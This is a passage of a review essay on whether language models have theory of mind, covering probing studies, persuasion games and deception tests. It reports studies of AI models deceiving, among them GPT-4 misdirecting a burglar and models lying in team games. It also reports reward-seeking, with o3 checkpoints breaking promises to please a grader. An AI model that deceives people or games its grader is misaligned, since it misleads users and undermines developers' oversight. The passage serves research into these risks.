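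Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They require only that a language model's predictions come from one set of principles about how mental states cause behaviour, even if those principles are not human. In their first setting, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o had to predict which one he would open, given what he liked and what he believed was inside each. Across all 243 combinations, a model of human reasoning fitted GPT-4o's answers better than any simpler rule the researchers tried.

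They then moved the same choices to a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated only moderately (0.48). When it had to infer mental states from actions, its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly well across settings (0.78), but those about desires hardly did (0.18).

The two settings are not quite equivalent, though. Someone who likes apples and dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who likes action and dislikes romance has to sit through both in an action-romance, so a sensible observer might make different predictions in the two settings. This objection does not apply to the third experiment, which stayed within one setting at a time. If GPT-4o infers from an action that a character likes apples, it should predict that same action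 when told that he likes apples, but in the experiment it often failed to do so.

That is a real inconsistency, but Muchovej and colleagues go too far in calling the predictions and inferences "unrelated", because the two can be related without agreeing perfectly. They also tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expect other models to behave similarly, but the reasoning models described earlier might check their predictions against their inferences, and testing GPT-4o can't show whether they do.

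Riemer and colleagues (2025) make a third complaint, that predicting others is different from adapting to them. Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, give an example from a negotiation over camping supplies. The model correctly infers that its partner wants firewood, but when simply told to negotiate, it offers water. This failure matters a lot to anyone who wants to use such a model, but it is weaker evidence about theory of mind, because a person can understand exactly what someone wants and still negotiate badly. The model may have planned badly or failed to use its inference.

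### Reading a belief from a model's activations

If behaviour alone can't settle how a model gets its answers, we can examine its internals. As a language model processes text, it turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer. A probe is a small statistical model used to test whether some fact can be inferred from these activations.

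Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, stories like Noor's, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." They recorded the activations *x* of each attention head, a component that moves information between words, at the end of the text. They then trained a probe to estimate the probability that the statement was true:

*ŷ* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *w* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. One set of probes learned to predict whether the statement was true, and another whether Noor would think it true. Her belief differs from the truth only when she has missed the swap.

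The probe could predict the facts from many heads. It could not predict the character's belief from most heads, but it could from a group in the middle layers, with more than 80% accuracy on stories it was not trained on. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for LLaVA-Next-Video, which takes video as input.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

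Zhu and colleagues did this by pushing the activations in the direction that their probes associated with false statements that the character believes. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while a push in a random direction left it at 33%. Accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%, so the push may partly have made Mistral more likely to answer "mistaken" whatever the story. That can't be the whole effect, because the share of stories on which Mistral got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, and a model that always answered "mistaken" would never get both right. Pushing along the direction for the character's belief alone did not help. The experiment shows that these activations affect the answers, but not what computation they are part of.

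### How a model looks up a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps a model takes to work out what a character believes. They studied Llama-3-70B in most detail and found similar results in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. In their stories, two people working in a restaurant each fill a different container with a different drink. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person couldn't have seen it filled.

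The mechanism works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half kept on the coat and the other given to its owner. While reading, the model tags each person, container and drink as first or second in the story. It stores the person's and container's tags with the matching drink. When the question names a person and a container, the model uses their tags to find the drink's tag, then uses that tag to retrieve the drink. Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a "lookback".

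They tested this by running the model on two stories and copying activations from one run into the other. Suppose the answer is "coffee" in the first story and "tea" in the second, which has different drinks and reverses the order of the characters. Copying activations from a late layer changed the first story's answer to "tea", as expected if the model had already retrieved the word by then. But copying from somewhat earlier layers changed it to "beer", the other drink in the first story. The model had received the second story's tag and used it to look up a drink in the first. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because "beer" was not the correct answer to either story.

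In a further step, when told that Bob could see Carla, the model created another tag linking the two and used it to bring in information about her. Copying the relevant activations from a story where Bob could see Carla into one where he couldn't changed the answer from "unknown" to the correct drink.

These models were therefore not just repeating a memorised Sally-Anne answer. But much of the mechanism is record-keeping that would work equally well for questions that don't involve minds. If neither person can see the other, the model can answer what Bob believes is in his cup from what he put there. The stories also state explicitly who can observe whom, so they don't test whether the model can infer that someone has seen something. The researchers studied only stories that the model answered correctly, so their results don't show how often it succeeds.

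Li and colleagues looked for the same kind of information in two smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They had each model read a dialogue, then inserted its activations into a second copy of the model, which answered questions about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. On negotiation dialogues, Llama's accuracy about desires was roughly 35–41% when the activations came from the first few layers, but under 10% when they came from layer 15 onwards. Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers.

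This seems to conflict with Zhu's finding about middle layers, but the methods differ. Zhu's probe can do little more than add up numbers, whereas Li's second copy is a whole language model. Early activations stay close to the original words, so the second copy could have worked out the mental states itself. Li and colleagues also trained the early layers to give the second copy better information, and report that this improved negotiation and persuasion dialogues. That is useful for building dialogue systems, but it is better evidence of what training can add than of what the models already had.

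### How much can language statistics explain?

Models may succeed on all these tests only because some words tend to follow others. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked whether what people pick up from word patterns could account for how they answer false-belief questions. They gave 192 short unexpected-transfer passages to 41 open models and compared the probabilities of the object's old and new locations as the next word. In half the passages, the character saw the object being moved.

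Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy and the best reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. For every model, whether the character had seen the move still helped predict people's answers after the researchers accounted for the model's probabilities. So the word patterns these models learned did not fully explain how people do the task.

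Learning from text did seem to be enough to explain a smaller effect. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the passage ended "John thinks the book is in the..." than when it ended "John looks for the book in the...". The effect was about as large in people as in the average model. A likely reason is that people often say "John thinks" when they doubt that John is right, and a model can learn this from text. The wording of a test can therefore push a model towards the false-belief answer, regardless of what the character saw.

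The study doesn't show the most that models could learn from text, because larger models generally did better and the sample left out the strongest commercial systems. Trott and colleagues did test seven larger open models, with up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), but these scored between 57.8% and 73.4%, so size alone did not close the gap. About half of the main sample had also been trained to follow instructions, so the results are an imperfect measure of what models can learn from word patterns alone.

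## What does machine mentalizing mean for deception and cooperation?

Most of the tests described so far give a model a story and ask about a character's beliefs. To help or mislead a real person, a model has to infer what that person wants and believes from their actions. Bayesian inverse planning is a mathematical account of this inference. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set it out in 2009 to explain how people interpret each other's actions.

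Planning goes from a mind to an action: someone who wants a thing and believes it is in a certain place will probably look there. Inverse planning runs the same model backwards. The observer lists some combinations of belief and desire, gives each a prior probability, and works out how likely each one makes the action that the person took. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination after the action:

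*P*(mind | action) = *P*(action | mind) × *P*(mind) / *P*(action)

Suppose a user searches folder A. A report used to be there, but a colleague has moved it. An assistant program considers two explanations:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of searching A | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the report, wrongly thinks it is in A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Wants something else | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

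The products add up to 0.31, and 0.24 divided by 0.31 is about 0.77. So the user is probably looking for the report in the wrong place, although this was the less likely explanation before the search. A helper would use this estimate to tell the user where the report is now, while a deceiver could use it to exploit the mistake, for instance by confirming that the report is in folder A. The search is informative only because the two likelihoods differ. If they were equal, the probabilities would stay at 0.3 and 0.7.

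ToMnet, the neural network that Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), learned to predict behaviour without being given explanations for it or a model of planning. In the task that *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes, it observed artificial agents collecting coloured squares and predicted their next moves in new scenes. Its weights captured what the agents had in common, while a list of numbers computed from each agent's past behaviour captured how that agent differed. After training on agents that could not see all of their surroundings, ToMnet predicted that they would act on false beliefs. *ToMCAT* (2025) applies the method to agents that work in teams. It describes training as providing a Bayesian prior over kinds of agent, which the network updates by watching a particular teammate.

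### Does deception need theory of mind?

On a strict view, deception requires theory of mind, because the deceiver's plan depends on someone else believing something false. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) takes this argument from Wimmer and Perner. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a looser definition that does not require intention. An output counts as deceptive if it contradicts information available to the model and would help the model carry out its instructions if a trusting reader acted on it.

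The looser definition of deception makes sense for judging risk, since a false report can do the same damage whatever produced it. But it covers behaviour with very different causes. Suppose users give a chatbot higher ratings when it sounds confident. Training on those ratings would favour confident answers, including false ones, so the chatbot could mislead people without representing what any of them believe. It would sound just as confident to an expert who already knew the truth, whereas a model that planned around users' beliefs would have no reason to tell the expert the same falsehood.

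Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives an even simpler case. A program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, although nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone. To test whether a model is doing more than this, Shkolnikov proposes comparing two kinds of false report. A model that has made the trade can keep its gains by denying it, but a model that has not traded gains nothing by confessing. If models prefer the false denial to the false confession, that would be evidence that the advantage affects what they report. In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found some deceptive-looking behaviour that lacked the proposed mechanism. Other experiments showed that what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference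 for a misleading answer.

### Can a language model intend to change a belief?

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that a language model cannot intend to give anyone a belief, but leaves open whether it can have intentions about other things. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tiehen holds that no system can learn causes from correlations unless it starts with some causal assumptions, and that standard language models start with none. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. This is probably because droughts lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain, but the correlation fits equally well with prayer causing rain. Tiehen considers theory of mind to be a theory of how mental states cause behaviour, so a model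 that doesn't understand causes would have no concept of belief and could not intend to give anyone one. Tiehen suggests that models pass false-belief tests by learning how words such as "belief" and "pain" correlate with other words.

The conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a correlation. Training text contains reports of experiments and explanations of why people did things, as well as records like Murcia's. Reinforcement learning also gives a model feedback that depends on its own actions, which is closer to an experiment than to reading church records. Tiehen notes that some researchers are more optimistic about causal reasoning in language models, and he sets simulation theory aside. So the argument gives a reason for doubt, but settling the question also requires evidence about what models do.

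*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) describes one test in which a burglar asks which room holds an expensive item, and the model, told that it wants to prevent the theft, must choose a room to point out. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room in 98% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the story had no burglar and gave no reason to mislead the visitor. GPT-4 could therefore choose a false answer when it served a purpose, as Shkolnikov's comparison requires. Shkolnikov objects that the purpose came from the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about whether models develop deceptive aims of their own.

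A harder version suggests that GPT-4 was not planning very carefully around the burglar's beliefs. A friend warns that the burglar expects a trick, so the best move is to point to the room that holds the item. GPT-4 did this only 12% of the time. It usually repeated the simple trick, which would have sent this burglar straight to the item. Asking it to reason step by step about everyone's beliefs raised the figure to 70%. Hagendorff makes no claim about the models' inner states, so his results do not directly contradict Tiehen, who says he would find it much more persuasive if models regularly lied or made threats to achieve their goals.

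### Persuading a bot and persuading people

Riemer and colleagues complain that predicting others is different from adapting to them, so tests are needed in which models have to act. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) presents one such test, in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target is a simple bot that lacks four facts about the proposals. It will choose the persuader's favourite if it learns two particular facts, but another proposal if it learns all four. Which two facts work depends on what the bot already knows and what it values. The persuader can see this information in the "revealed" condition but has to ask for it in the "hidden" condition.

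OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games, compared with 22% for people. In the hidden games, people won 29% and o1-preview did not do significantly better than the 10% the researchers allowed for chance. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the newer o3, then replaced the bot with people, some playing a role with assigned values and others acting on their own.

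| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

With human targets, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only in the revealed games, and the 94% comes from just 18 games. Still, o3 could clearly persuade people without being told what they thought. In the hidden role-play games, it asked about the target's knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game and instead gave out many facts. The same messages would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of those games.

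Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade without planning around another person's mental states. That seems right about these games, but the bot was also unusually hard to persuade. It never volunteered information, and when two proposals looked equally good it kept its first choice. People, by contrast, often told the persuader what they cared about and may have been happy to go along when they had nothing to lose. The researchers acknowledge that o3's failure with the bot could also come from poor planning over several steps. Human persuaders did no better against the bot when they could see what it knew and valued, so working out its mental states cannot have been their main difficulty.

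Persuasion in these games was not necessarily manipulation. People playing a role almost never chose worse than the bot would have with the same information, and in 19% of games they chose better. But the results mean that a model that fails a theory-of-mind test may still be good at changing people's minds.

### Creating beliefs by moving things

Someone can also create a belief without saying anything. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally-Anne test so that the model has to give Sally the mistaken belief instead of predicting where she will look. The model can send characters in and out of rooms and move objects. Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, and some require the model to bring about up to three beliefs at once.

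GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. The comparison is rough because each task had only one human attempt, and people used a click-and-drag display while the models used text. GPT-5's success also varied more than people's did between settings such as a hotel and a military base.

Slater and colleagues also gave the models a question-and-answer version of every task. On tasks that involved false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84% of the question versions but only 34% of the versions in which it had to act. GPT-5 passed 77% of the question versions and 80% of the acting versions, and on 74 tasks it passed the acting version but failed the question version. A good score on story questions can therefore overstate one model's ability to act on others' beliefs and miss some of another model's ability.

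All the models, like the people, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It is a weak sign because the difference need not reflect any reluctance to deceive. Creating a false belief is harder, since the model has to control what the character doesn't see. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested.

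### What a model knows about itself

Premack and Woodruff's definition of theory of mind included attributing mental states to oneself as well as to others. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested both in a team game. The model reads about objects moving between containers while players enter and leave a room. It then learns which player will have to name the contents of a container, and can tell or ask a player something, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, so the model should tell a teammate the answer only if the teammate doesn't already know it. If the model's own character left the room while others stayed, the contents may have changed, so it should ask.

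Ackerman tested 28 models. When they had to choose without writing out their reasoning, recent ones matched people at judging what a teammate knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising that their own information might be out of date. With written reasoning, several recent models matched people on this too. The ten human participants served mainly to check that the tasks were clear, so their results are a poor basis for finer comparisons.

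The models' errors went beyond choosing the wrong action. When Ackerman asked six models directly, without written reasoning, they described a teammate's false belief correctly 99.7% of the time but answered only 61.5% of questions about their own knowledge correctly. This is probably because the models treat the story as complete, although the rules say that it leaves out whatever happens in the room while their character is away. Their worse performance on themselves than on others fits poorly with the idea that models understand others by simulating them with a model of themselves.

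The game also comes closer to providing the evidence Tiehen asks for. Players may lie but are not told to. A lie is worth telling only if the opponent currently believes the truth. Models that wrote out their reasoning lied more often, and were much better at lying when it would help and passing when the opponent was already wrong. Ackerman cannot rule out that they were following patterns from stories about deception. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier versions, so greater ability did not lead to more lying here.

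### Winning without predicting

Games with many rounds show whether a model can adapt to an opponent. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used two such games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect, and the employee earns points by anticipating the employer. GPT-5's earnings as the employee did not differ significantly from people's. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three types of computer opponent. It also did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

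Sohail and colleagues also asked some models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, but its predictions were significantly less accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. Groups that changed their choices more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped Gemini by making it less repetitive. The mathematical model that best fitted Gemini's choices after this prompt describes a player who anticipates how its own moves will affect the opponent. Because Gemini's predictions were so poor, neither the higher payoff nor the model's fit is convincing evidence that it was mentalizing.

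Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, avoided this problem by using programmed opponents whose beliefs they could look up. In a hide-and-seek game, GPT-5.4 matched the best choice in 67% of decisions, and in 96% when the researchers told it what the opponent believed. When it had to work out that belief from earlier rounds, its squared error was more than twice what it would have been if it had always answered 50%. The tests were small, and the first had only 54 decisions in each condition. But the results fit the pattern in the persuasion games, where o1-preview and o3 were much better at using information about the bot's mind than at obtaining it.

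### Users and graders

Winnie Street argued in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) that theory of mind in language models brings opportunities and risks. People's instructions are usually incomplete, and an assistant that can infer what they want and already know will follow them better. The same inferences could help a model manipulate someone, as in the folder example.

Training could push a model's mentalizing in the wrong direction, because the model's rewards come from a grader, usually an automated program that scores its answers. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers intend, so good behaviour is not evidence of one motive over the other.

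In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created a case in which the explanations predict different actions. They took saved versions of o3 from a training run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

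The version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did much more to make it honest than to make it dishonest. They may also have drawn attention to honesty in general, but that cannot explain why the late version followed the grader's supposed preference over the leadership's so strongly.

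Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training went on. Their choices changed little when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it thinks its grader wants. It does not show how the released o3 behaves, since these versions had no safety training. It also does not show that the models think of the grader as having a mind, because they could have learned only what a scoring program rewards. A better grasp of people's intentions would not fix the problem, since the late version sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and broke the promise anyway.
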